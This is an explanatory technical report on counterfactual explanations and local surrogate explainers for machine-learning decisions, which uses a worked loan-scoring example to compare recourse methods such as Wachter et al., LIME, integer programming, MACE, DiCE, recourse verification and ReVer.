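# Feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations, and the objectives of local surrogate explanations

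## What counterfactual explanations and local surrogates are

Counterfactual explanations and local surrogates are two ways to explain a single output of a machine-learning model to someone who cannot see, or could not follow, its inner workings. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that receives a different, usually desired, prediction. A local surrogate is a simple model, such as a short weighted sum or a small decision tree, fitted to the complex model's outputs on inputs near the original. Both treat the complex model as a black box, using only its outputs on chosen inputs. Much of the interest in them comes from decisions about people, such as those in lending and hiring, and both are still widely used. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), counterfactuals are almost the only method used to advise people on how to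 reverse a decision. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes LIME, a local surrogate method from 2016, as widely adopted.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. Its model computes

$$\text{score} = 0.05 \times \text{income} - 0.10 \times \text{debt} + 0.06 \times \text{age} - 3.2$$

with income and debt in thousands of pounds and age in years, and the bank approves anyone who scores zero or above. She earns 30, owes 10 and is 30 years old, so her score is 1.5 − 1.0 + 1.8 − 3.2 = −0.9. Real credit models are far more complicated, but with a formula this short it is possible to check by hand what each method returns.

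The bank could tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of 48. Or an analyst could fit a simple model around her case and give her a feature attribution, which is one number per feature, meant to show how much that feature contributed to the prediction.

### The nearest counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the counterfactual approach the form that most later work starts from. They were examining whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that an explanation can help the person concerned without conveying the model's internal logic. It should help the person understand the reasons for the decision, give grounds for contesting it, and show what could change to get the desired result in future,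 as long as the model stays the same.

Their method searches for the changed case that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the original case, $x'$ the changed one, $f$ the model, $y'$ the output wanted and $d$ a measure of distance. The squared term is a penalty for missing the wanted output, the distance term is a penalty for straying from the original case, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In practice a program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again, until the output is close enough to the target. With a complex model the search can get stuck at a poor solution, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random cases and keep the best result. (Some papers write the formula differently. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, put $\lambda$ on the distance term, where raising it would drag the answer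 back towards the starting case.)

For the distance they suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

which adds up the changes to all the features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation. To get this figure for income, take the median income in the data, note how far each person's income lies from it, and take the median of those gaps. It is a measure of typical spread that a few very rich applicants barely affect. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a common scale.

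Let the typical spreads be 10 for income, 4 for debt and 10 for age. Three single changes bring the applicant's score to exactly zero:

| Change | New value | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Age +15 | 45 | 15 / 10 = 1.5 |
| Income +18 | 48 | 18 / 10 = 1.8 |
| Debt −9 | 1 | 9 / 4 = 2.25 |

The nearest counterfactual differs only in being 15 years older. Combining changes does not give a nearer one, because one spread of age adds 0.6 to the score, more than one spread of income (0.5) or one spread less debt (0.4). The search approaches this answer as $\lambda$ grows. At $\lambda = 1$ the best case is only 1.1 years older and still scores −0.83; at $\lambda = 10$ it is 13.6 years older and scores −0.08.

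Straight-line (Euclidean) distance, measured in the same spreads, would have given a different answer because it favours many small changes over one large one. The nearest approved case would then have 5.8 more income, 1.9 less debt and 7 more years. Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum of absolute changes because it tends to leave most features alone, making the result easier to understand. They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, they looked for a case with an average prediction. With plain Euclidean distance, the search produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the sum of absolute changes, measured in spreads, it left the grade average alone and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

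A sensible distance still does not rescue the loan applicant. It compares features by how much they vary from person to person, and age varies a good deal, but that has no bearing on how hard it is for her to become 45. As advice the counterfactual is useless. It does better on the other two aims: she learns that her age counted against her, which she might well want to contest. The law students are a starker case. For two of the five, the counterfactual included being white. Nobody can act on that, but it is good evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. (The reverse inference fails, since a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not prove that race was irrelevant.)

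Wachter and colleagues wrote that the most helpful counterfactual may depend on which variables can change, and they recommended offering several, which leaves someone to choose among them. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, Sokol and Flach (2019) generated counterfactuals for decision trees trained on two sets of credit data. They found that a case usually has several counterfactuals of equal length, with no settled way to pick among them. Some were odd. For example, one applicant who was refused a loan of £836 would have succeeded by asking for £663 or less, or for an amount between £883 and £1,285. This result exposes a flaw in the model more than it helps the applicant.

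*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates two questions that a refused loan applicant might have: what profile would have got the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile. The formula above gives only the profile. Recourse, a person's ability to obtain the desired prediction through actions open to them, also requires knowing the actions.

### Valid, plausible, actionable, feasible

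A counterfactual is *valid* if it receives the desired prediction. For the loan applicant, an income of 48 is valid, but 45 is not, because it leaves her at −0.15.

A counterfactual is *plausible* if it resembles cases in the data. A 45-year-old who earns 30 and owes 10 is an ordinary bank customer, so the age counterfactual is plausible as well as valid. A 105-year-old with no income and a debt of 31 also scores exactly zero, but probably resembles no customer in the bank's data.

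A change is *actionable* if the person could make it. The applicant could pay off 9 of her 10 in debt if she has the savings, but probably not otherwise, so the same change can be actionable for one applicant and not for another.

*Feasible* is the strictest of these terms. A feasible change must respect the causal relations among the features and belong to the action set, which is the set of all feature changes permitted from a given starting case. If the applicant can reach an income of 48 only by borrowing 5 to pay for a course, she cannot reach the case with income 48 and debt 10, even though it is valid and plausible. She would instead have income 48 and debt 15, score −0.5, and be refused again. The cases she can reach through permitted changes form her reachable set.

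A counterfactual can be plausible without being actionable. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a Middle Eastern doctoral student whom the United States refuses a visa. Students from other countries with similar records get visas, so a counterfactual with a different birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it. The properties can also conflict. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that requiring actionable changes may leave no counterfactual to offer.

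Researchers define feasibility and actionability differently. Karimi and colleagues treat them as the same thing. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, call a counterfactual feasible if it respects the causal model and actionable if the person could reasonably carry it out, so advising an elderly person to age another 20 years is feasible but not actionable. In *FACE*, feasibility concerns whether the data contain enough cases similar to the counterfactual and to the points on the path to it, which is closer to what others call plausibility. This report's usage is closest to that of Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, who require a feasible counterfactual to meet both actionability and causal constraints and who keep plausibility separate. A method's success rate at producing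 "feasible" counterfactuals is therefore hard to interpret without checking the paper's definition.

### Fitting a simple model near the case

A local surrogate starts from the same refusal and yields a different kind of object. There are many such methods, but Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, reduce them to a common recipe:

1. Generate a set of inputs near the case.
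2. Feed them to the black box and record its outputs.
3. Optionally, give each input a weight according to its closeness to the case.
4. Fit a simple model to the inputs, outputs and weights.

The inputs with their weights make up the *neighbourhood*. *Fidelity* is how closely the simple model's outputs match the black box's on a stated set of inputs, and *coverage* is how large a region the simple model is meant to describe. The simple model can imitate the black box more easily over a small region, but the explanation then holds for little beyond the case being explained.

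LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the best-known instance. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation of a case $x$ as

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $G$ is a family of simple models and $g$ is one candidate from it. The function $\pi_x$ weights each sampled input by its closeness to $x$. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the weighted inputs, and $\Omega(g)$ measures how complicated $g$ is, for example by the number of features it uses. LIME returns $\xi(x)$, the candidate with the lowest sum of $\mathcal{L}$ and $\Omega(g)$.

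Ribeiro and colleagues work out in detail the version where $g$ is a weighted sum of features and $\mathcal{L}$ is a sum of squared errors. Each error is weighted by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the input's distance from $x$ and $\sigma$ is a width that the analyst sets. An input at distance $\sigma$ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02. $\Omega$ rules out any model with more than $K$ features. For a text, the sampled inputs are copies with some words removed, and the explanation is a short list of words with their weights in $g$.

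In one example, LIME is applied to a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts outside its training set. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This explanation helps a developer decide whether to trust the classifier, but the developer does not want to turn an atheist post into a Christian one.

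A surrogate can mislead a refused applicant who wants a different result. Wachter and colleagues drew a wavy curve of a score against a single variable and looked for a value that would bring the score down to −10. A straight line that matched the curve exactly at the starting point put the answer at −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. A counterfactual search gave 2.15, which was correct. They also acknowledged that the counterfactual would not help someone who wanted to know the slope at their own position. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about people with different aims in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*. A refused customer may want to know how they differ from similar customers whom the bank accepted, while a regulator looks for discrimination in the same model, and one explanation is unlikely to suit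 both.

The results of both methods depend on which changed inputs they consider. If the counterfactual search may change any input, the loan applicant's nearest approved case is herself at age 45. If age must stay fixed, it is herself with an income of 48. A surrogate's result can depend on where the analyst samples. The bank's formula is a weighted sum, so an analyst who can see the scores will recover the weights 0.05, −0.10 and 0.06 from almost any neighbourhood. But the closest approved case is about 1.03 spreads from the applicant in straight-line distance. If the bank reveals only approvals and refusals, an analyst who samples only within one spread of her will see only refusals, and the best-fitting weighted sum will give income, debt and age a weight of zero each.

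## Rules about which features a person can change

The obvious way to avoid telling the loan applicant to become 15 years older is to stop the search from changing her age. A real lender would need many more rules than that. Nobody can hold half a credit card, and someone who stops being single has to become something else. Researchers write such rules as constraints on the change to each feature. If $x$ is the starting case and $a$ lists one change per feature, the new case is $x+a$. In this notation the action set $A(x)$ holds every permitted $a$, including the option of changing nothing, and the reachable set is

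$$R_A(x)=\{x+a : a\in A(x)\}$$

The action set depends on $x$ because the changes a person can make depend on their current features. For example, a person without a doctorate can earn one but cannot later lose it.

### Kinds of rule

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) expresses the common kinds of rule as formulas that a solver can handle. In the table, $a_j$ is the change to feature $j$ and $x'_j=x_j+a_j$ is its new value.

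| Kind of rule | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | The number of dependants stays the same | $a_j=0$ |
| One-way change | A first-time applicant can become a repeat applicant, but not the reverse | $a_j\ge 0$ |
| Whole numbers | A person has between 0 and 10 accounts | $a_j\in\mathbb{Z},\ \ 0\le x'_j\le 10$ |
| Category encoding | A person is either married or single | $x'_{\text{married}},\,x'_{\text{single}}\in\{0,1\},\ \ x'_{\text{married}}+x'_{\text{single}}=1$ |
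| Logical implication | A person without a job works no hours | $x'_{\text{hours}}\le 168\,x'_{\text{employed}}$ |
| Deterministic causal implication | A longer account history makes a person older | $a_{\text{history}}\le a_{\text{age}}$ |

Models take numbers as inputs, so a category such as marital status is encoded as several yes-or-no columns. Without a rule that only one of these columns can be on, a search could recommend that someone be both married and single. Ordered bands need another rule because they overlap. If one column records an income of at least 3,000 a month and another records at least 10,000, the second can be on only when the first is too.

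The 168 in the logical rule is the number of hours in a week. The formula requires the hours worked to be 0 when "employed" is 0, and allows any number up to 168 when "employed" is 1.

"Deterministic" means that the effect always follows, by a known amount. Age is the usual example because people cannot act on it, but it changes while they act. Banning any change in age is too strict for a model that also uses account history, because with $a_{\text{age}}=0$ the last rule in the table makes it impossible to build up any history. Kothari and colleagues let age respond to other changes in one of their credit datasets, so each extra year at an address makes the applicant a year older.

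### Why links between features cause trouble

Immutability, one-way and whole-number rules each restrict a single feature, so a program can enforce them by giving every feature its own list of allowed values and choosing only from that list. Separate lists cannot express encoding rules and implications, because these restrict combinations of features.

Suppose the loan applicant can raise her income by up to 10, but only by taking a course that adds 5 to her debt, and that she has savings of 8 to pay off debt. Taken separately, her income can end up anywhere from 30 to 40 and her debt anywhere from 2 to 15. A search that checks each feature separately would offer her an income of 40 with a debt of 6, because this lies inside both ranges and scores exactly zero. But she cannot reach that combination, and no permitted change gets her the loan. If she takes the course, her debt is at least 7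 and her best score is −0.1. If she does not, her income stays at 30, and paying off 8 of her debt also leaves her at −0.1.

The course is also an either-or choice, so a search cannot move gradually from one option to the other. Each such choice doubles the number of combinations to consider.

Sabu and colleagues found the same difference between single-feature rules and linked ones. Their method draws random cases from a probability distribution. They can build single-feature rules into the distribution so that every draw obeys them, but they can enforce causal rules only by discarding the draws that break them. They also discard draws that fail to get the desired prediction. On two of their three datasets, only about 18% of draws passed both checks.

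### Integer programming for linear models

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treated the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It works for linear models, which, like the bank's, add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Each actionable feature gets a finite list of permitted changes, and the solver picks at most one from each list:

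$$\begin{aligned}
\min\ & \sum_j\sum_k c_{jk}\,v_{jk}\\
\text{subject to}\ & \sum_j w_j a_j\ \ge\ -\text{score}(x)\\
& a_j=\sum_k a_{jk}\,v_{jk},\qquad u_j+\sum_k v_{jk}=1,\qquad u_j,\,v_{jk}\in\{0,1\}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $w_j$ is the model's weight on feature $j$, $a_{jk}$ is the $k$-th permitted change to that feature and $c_{jk}$ is its cost. The switch $v_{jk}$ is 1 if the solver picks that change, and $u_j$ is 1 if it leaves the feature unchanged. The first constraint requires the changes to bring the score up to zero. Users can add constraints that link the switches, for example that at most one of a group of features may change.

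The loan applicant needs 0.9 more points. Suppose her age is fixed, her income can rise by at most 10, and her debt can fall by at most 10, with distance measured in typical spreads as before. Raising income adds more points per spread than reducing debt, but income reaches its cap after adding 0.5. The other 0.4 has to come from paying off 4 of debt. The closest permitted counterfactual is an income of 40 and a debt of 6, at a distance of 1 + 1 = 2. Paying off 9 of debt and leaving income unchanged would give a distance of 2.25.

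With tighter caps of 5 and 6, she can gain at most 0.05 × 5 + 0.10 × 6 = 0.85, which leaves her at −0.05. Her refusal is therefore a fixed prediction, an adverse prediction that no permitted change can alter.

With many features, an analyst could not check this by hand, and trying every combination would take too long. Integer-programming solvers avoid most of the work by discarding a whole group of combinations at once when even the best one in it would fail to change the decision or would be harder to make than a change already found. If a solver discards every combination without finding one that works, it has proved that the person has no recourse under those rules. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, a commercial solver took less than a tenth of a second per person to return either the easiest change or this proof.

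They also worked out when fixed predictions can arise in a linear model that gives both outcomes. If the model uses only actionable features, everyone has recourse. If features have no limits, a single actionable one is enough, since the loan applicant can always get approval by earning 48. Someone can lack recourse only if the model uses an immutable feature and the other features have limits. A critic could therefore dismiss a finding of "no recourse" as the result of limits that are too tight. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits for this reason. Some people will then have recourse only through drastic changes, but those changes will have high costs.

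For audits, they measure cost as the largest percentile shift required on any one feature. A cost of 0.25 means that the person must move past at least a quarter of the population on some feature. In one audit, they trained nine models to predict default among 30,000 credit-card customers, varying only the strength of a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. With a weak penalty, every customer had recourse, at a median cost of 0.20. With a strong one, some customers had no recourse, and the median cost for the rest was 0.39. Test error hardly changed, so someone choosing among the models by accuracy alone would have had no reason to notice the problem. The strong penalty had removed actionable features, and the customers without recourse were stuck because of an immutable feature that recorded whether they had ever defaulted on a loan. A lender could instead record whether they had defaulted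 recently.

Another audit trained one model on a full set of borrowers and a second on the same set without anyone under 35. Both models approved the same share of people. The median cost of the changes young adults needed to make to be approved was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

To give a person several options, Ustun and colleagues solve the program, add a constraint that rules out the combination of features just used, and solve again. The method can suggest senseless changes if the rules allow them. In the audit on young adults, they allowed every feature except age and number of dependants to increase or decrease. The options for one 28-year-old included raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one.

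For a model that is not linear, they considered approximating it near the person with a linear model, as LIME does, and running the integer program on that. This may find changes that work, but it cannot prove that none exist, because any proof would apply only to the linear model.

### Logic solvers for trees and small networks

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, found a way to keep the guarantee for other kinds of model. Their method, MACE, translates the model into a logical formula that is true exactly when a given output belongs to a given input. A decision tree becomes a set of clauses, one for each path from root to leaf. In a neural network, a unit that passes on positive values $z$ and replaces negative ones with zero becomes

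$$(\tilde z=z\ \wedge\ z\ge 0)\ \vee\ (\tilde z=0\ \wedge\ z<0)$$

where $\tilde z$ is the unit's output. The rules about features become formulas too: $x'_j=x_j$ for an immutable feature, $x'_j\ge x_j$ for one that can only rise. So does the statement that the new case lies within distance $\delta$ of the old one. MACE joins all of these with "and" and passes them to a satisfiability solver, a program that either returns a case making the whole formula true or proves that there is none.

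Each solver run determines only whether an answer exists within distance $\delta$, so MACE searches for the nearest one by repeatedly halving the interval of possible distances. For the loan applicant with caps of 10 and 10, the farthest permitted case is at distance 3.5. The first run therefore searches within 1.75, and it finds no approved case. The next three runs find one within 2.63 and within 2.19, but not within 1.97. Together, the four runs prove that the nearest permitted answer is between 1.97 and 2.19 away (it is at 2). About 17 runs are enough to narrow an interval of length 1 to a hundred-thousandth. If the solver finds nothing even at the greatest possible distance, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

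Karimi and colleagues used MACE to test the effect of a rule against changing age. They trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then studied 500 people it predicted did not. When distance was the sum of all changes, the nearest counterfactual changed age for 20.4% of them and lowered it for 7.4%. Forbidding changes to age doubled the distance for those affected, on average. When distance was the largest single change, the nearest counterfactual changed age for 84.4%, and the rule raised the distance by about a third. Karimi and colleagues take these results as a sign that the forest's predictions depend strongly on age. The 84.4% is weak evidence for that, because under the second distance a change in age does not add to the distance as long as some other feature changes more.

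The MACE paper calls its rules "plausibility" constraints, but they govern which features may change and what values each may take, and do not check whether the whole case resembles the data. MACE is "model-agnostic" in that it handles many types of model, but it needs access to the model's internals, so it does not work on a black box. It can also be slow. It took seconds for logistic regression, a linear model whose output is a probability, and mostly under two minutes for trees and forests. For a tiny neural network, with two layers of ten units, the average was a few minutes on a dataset with five features but about 12 hours in the slowest setting on the census data.

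### Gradient search, with filtering afterwards

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, gave up the guarantee in exchange for a search that copes with larger models. Their method, DiCE, looks for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ at once by minimising

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k)$$

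The first two terms resemble those of Wachter and colleagues, except that the penalty yloss is zero once the output clears the threshold by a margin. A squared penalty would keep pushing the output towards a perfect score, so the person would be told to change more than they need to. The third term rewards sets whose members differ from one another. DiCE starts from random cases and adjusts them by gradient descent on this expression for up to 5,000 steps. This requires information about how the model's output changes with small changes in the inputs, which is less than MACE needs but more than a black box provides.

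Users can set a permitted range for each feature and block features from changing. Without such limits, the counterfactuals can be absurd. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one counterfactual with a prediction of high income was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree.

Rules that link features are hard to build into this kind of search. DiCE treats the yes-or-no columns that encode a category as numbers between 0 and 1, adds a penalty if they do not sum to 1, and picks the largest at the end. For causal rules, Mothilal and colleagues generate the counterfactuals first and filter them afterwards. They tried two rules on the census data: nobody can lose a degree, and nobody can gain one without getting older. Nearly 80% of the counterfactuals changed the person's education, and more than a third of those broke one of the rules, mostly by adding a degree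 without raising the person's age. Mothilal and colleagues note that applying the rules during the search would be more efficient.

A more serious problem than inefficiency is that, if the filter removes everything, the analyst does not know whether the person has no recourse or the search looked in the wrong places. The loan applicant with caps of 5 and 6 shows the difficulty even without a filter. A gradient search confined to her ranges would stop in the corner at income 35 and debt 4, with a score of −0.05. Because the model is a weighted sum of three features, the analyst can easily see that this corner is the best she can do. If the model were a neural network, the analyst could not tell from the result whether the search had reached a true limit or got stuck.

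In a 2026 benchmark, Sabu and colleagues found that DiCE's suggestions followed the immutability and one-way rules 43.1% of the time on the census data and 0.4% of the time on a German credit dataset. Two methods built on mixed-integer programs, which allow both whole-number and continuous variables, satisfied the rules every time. DiCE can block features and restrict their ranges, so the 0.4% result may partly reflect how the benchmark configured it.

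### Proving that nothing will work

All of these methods set out to find a change that works. Kothari and colleagues define a different task, recourse verification, which is to establish whether a working change exists at all. It can have three outcomes:

- *Yes*: the method has found a permitted change that gets the desired prediction.
- *No*: the method has proved that every permitted change leaves the adverse prediction in place.
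- *Abstain*: the method has done neither.

Most generators of counterfactuals cannot establish that a person has no recourse, because they do not search exhaustively. They also fail in two ways. A *loophole* is a suggested change that breaks a rule, like the income of 40 and debt of 6 for the applicant who must pay for a course. A *blindspot* is a failure to return any change for someone who does have recourse. Loopholes are harder to notice than blindspots, because the applicant receives instructions that look fine but that nobody could carry out.

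Kothari and colleagues' verification method lists the whole reachable set and runs the model on every member. A solver finds the smallest permitted change and records the resulting case. The program then forbids that change and runs the solver again to find the next smallest, until no permitted changes remain. If the bank counts in whole thousands, the loan applicant with caps of 10 and 10 has 11 possible incomes and 11 possible debts, which makes 121 reachable cases. The bank's formula approves 47 of them. With caps of 5 and 6, there are 42 reachable cases and the formula approves none.

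The lists grow exponentially with the number of features, so the program first splits the features into groups that no rule connects. If no rule links income and debt, they form two groups. The solver lists 11 values for each, 22 in all, and the program combines them into the 121 cases without further solving. The course rule would join income and debt into one group, so the solver would have to list their combinations directly. If a list is still too long to finish, the program can stop early. The method then answers "yes" if the partial list contains an approved case and abstains otherwise.

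The reachable set depends on the rules and not on the model, so an auditor can build it once and use it to test any number of models from their outputs alone. Sometimes a model's false negative rate, the share of good cases it rejects, is enough to show that it provides recourse. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people who repaid their loans, and an applicant could change her features to match any of 60 of them. A model that rejects fewer than 60 of the 1,000 must accept at least one of those 60, so it gives her recourse. In general, a model provides recourse to $x$ whenever its false negative rate is below the share of good cases that lie in $R_A(x)$.

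Even the most accurate model can make fixed predictions, which a person has no way to change. In an example from Kothari and colleagues, a lender knows whether each applicant has applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Both answers can only change from no to yes. Of the 42 applicants for whom both are already yes, 27 would default and 15 would repay. The most accurate model refuses all 42. They cannot change either answer, so the 15 who would repay can never get a loan, and the lender never collects evidence that they would have repaid.

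Kothari and colleagues then audited logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models on three real lending datasets, including HELOC, which covers home-equity credit lines. Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees. The table gives the share of denied applicants whose prediction was fixed, meaning that no permitted change to their features could alter it.

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
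|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On HELOC, the three models ranked applicants by risk almost equally well, so a lender could have spared many people a fixed prediction by choosing either of the first two instead of the random forest, with little or no loss of accuracy. No type of model gave the fewest people fixed predictions on every dataset. The random forest gave the most on HELOC and German credit but almost none on Give Me Some Credit, where it was also clearly less accurate than the others.

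The same audit tested two other methods, DiCE and the integer program of Ustun and colleagues. As implemented, both could enforce rules on single features but not rules that link features. Among applicants denied by XGBoost on HELOC, DiCE suggested a change that broke a rule for 42.1% and returned no suggestion for 42.7%. The remaining 15% or so got a suggestion they could follow. Roughly half of those who got no suggestion did have recourse.

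The integer program did better when it reported that no change would work. On HELOC with logistic regression, those reports were always correct, because ignoring some of the rules can only enlarge the set of changes the program considers, and a smaller set can't contain a working change that the larger one lacks. Its suggestions were much less reliable. They broke a linked rule for 41.1% of denied applicants, including about 8% whose predictions were fixed and who should have been told that no change would work.

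The number of people who seem to have recourse depends on how many of the rules a method can enforce. With only the immutability and whole-number rules, the integer program returned a change for 99.9% of denied HELOC applicants. Adding the one-way rules lowered this to 85.9%. The share who actually had recourse under all the rules, calculated from the complete reachable sets, was 77.8%.

Even 77.8% is an upper limit, because Kothari and colleagues used only rules that hold for everyone, such as physical limits and the structure of the data. They left out personal rules, such as how much a given applicant can save, which would shrink the reachable sets further. A fixed prediction in this audit is therefore a sound reason to object to a model, but a person whose prediction can change in the audit may still be unable to make the change required.

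This reasoning holds only if the rules are indisputable. The loan applicant with caps of 5 and 6 had a best score of −0.05. If earning the extra 5 and paying off the 6 takes her a year, she will be 31, which adds 0.06 to her score and gets her the loan. Her prediction was fixed only because a rule froze her age. When people disagree about the rules, Kothari and colleagues suggest repeating the audit with only the rules everyone accepts.

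(A fixed prediction is not always a fault. A filter for abusive posts should not be open to reversal by superficial edits, and an auditor can use the same method to check that it is not.)

The method has two limits. The rules' effects must be certain, so it cannot handle a course that only might raise someone's income. The features must also be discrete, because nobody can list every possible value of a continuous one. In the lending audits, Kothari and colleagues sorted continuous features into bands before training the models, so the proofs are exact for those models but don't cover models that use the raw numbers. Random sampling from a continuous reachable set gives an estimate instead of a proof. The responsiveness score, which is the share of permitted changes to one feature that lead to the desired prediction, suits such estimates.

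### Whole groups with fixed predictions

Checking people one at a time also misses anyone who is not in the data. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) look for regions of the feature space in which every possible person has a fixed prediction. They call such a region *confined*, and call a region *responsive* if everyone in it has recourse. As an example of the harm fixed predictions can cause, they cite a model for allocating donor livers in the United Kingdom that ruled out young patients however ill they were.

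The ReVer method uses Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities. If a set of linear inequalities cannot all be true together, the lemma guarantees that they can be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added to give an obvious contradiction. In the loan applicant's case, let $i$ be the rise in her income and $d$ the fall in her debt. The caps require $i\le 5$ and $d\le 6$, and approval requires $0.05i+0.10d\ge 0.9$. Multiplying the first cap by 0.05 and the second by 0.10, then adding them, gives $0.05i+0.10d\le 0.85$. Together with the approval condition, this implies $0.9\le 0.85$, which is false. The multipliers 0.05 and 0.10 therefore prove that no change within the caps would get her approved, and anyone can check this without repeating the search.

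The same multipliers also cover other people. Anyone aged 30 or under who earns 30 or less and owes 10 or more has a score of −0.9 or lower, so none of them can get the loan under the same caps. A region like this, with a lower and an upper bound on each feature, is called a box. ReVer searches for the largest confined box and its multipliers at the same time, and can then exclude that box and look for the next. Each box is a short description that a developer or regulator can read, and finding it requires only the model and the rules, not data about individuals.

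Lawless and colleagues divided the HELOC feature space into 155 regions, each with its own combination of immutable characteristics, and trained a logistic regression model. An auditor who checked only the people in the training data would have declared 91.6% of the regions responsive. Using ReVer, they found that 54.2% were. In the 37.4% of regions that the auditor would have misjudged, some possible applicant had a fixed prediction that was not apparent from the training data. Lawless and colleagues call this error a blindspot, but Kothari and colleagues use the term for nearly the opposite error, failing to notice that someone has recourse. The gap probably overstates the number of real people affected, because a region includes every permitted combination of values within the range of the data, and some combinations may belong to nobody. On Give Me Some Credit, 18.3% of 715 regions were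 confined.

They also applied ReVer to a risk score used in criminal sentencing in Pennsylvania. The score's formula is public, but the data behind it are not. They held age and sex fixed and let everything about a person's criminal history change, subject to logical rules. Even so, two groups defined by age and sex could never come out as low-risk.

ReVer took less than five seconds per run on average, but it works only for linear models. Lawless and colleagues expect that tree ensembles would produce programs too large to solve. Boxes are also a crude shape. On each of their three datasets, Lawless and colleagues stopped after finding 100 confined boxes, with more still to find. ReVer can in theory handle continuous features by rounding the edges of the boxes to a chosen precision, but in the experiments they again sorted every continuous feature into bands. Neither reachable sets nor ReVer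 can supply a proof for trees or neural networks that take continuous inputs. A logic solver like the one MACE uses can in principle supply one, for one person at a time, if the model is small enough for the solver to finish.

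## Keeping the suggested case realistic

A change can satisfy every rule in the action set and still produce a case unlike any real one. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, give an example from credit-card data in which a model predicted that a client would default. The client's latest payment was 80, and the largest payment in the past six months was 110. The integer program of Ustun and colleagues generated a case with a latest payment of 6,010 and a different marital status, but left the six-month maximum at 110. Joshi and colleagues object that the payment is unrealistically large. The two figures are also inconsistent, since the latest payment counts towards the maximum.

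An analyst could add a rule linking these two features, but would have to think of every such rule in advance. Instead, methods designed for plausibility learn from data which combinations of values occur.

A model's predictions are also least reliable for unusual cases. It returns a prediction for every input, even one far from its training data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trained two models on measurements of iris flowers, and both were right on 78% of test cases. One model predicted the wrong class in a small pocket inside another class's region. The other confidently assigned a class to a distant corner that contained no flowers. Test accuracy is a poor guide to predictions in such regions, because the test cases come from the same places as the training cases. A counterfactual search can easily end up there, because it looks for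 any nearby input that changes the prediction.

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, show why the usual search has no protection against this. For a linear model, minimising the squared miss plus the squared distance amounts to finding the most probable $x'$ under

$$p(x'\mid x,y')\ \propto\ p(y'\mid x')\;p(x'\mid x)$$

The first factor favours cases with the desired output, and the second is a bell curve centred on the starting case. Neither depends on how common $x'$ is in the data.

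### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, changing a few pixels in a photograph of a bag can make a model label it a T-shirt. *CF-OPT* (2024) notes that searching for an adversarial example has the same mathematical form as searching for a counterfactual, because both involve finding the closest input that flips the prediction.

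The difference is whether the new prediction is right. If the loan applicant raises her income to 48, she is better able to repay, so the approval makes sense. Requesting a slightly larger loan, like one of the oddities that Sokol and Flach found, makes her no more likely to repay. If the model would approve her for that, it has made a mistake, which the lender may correct before she applies again.

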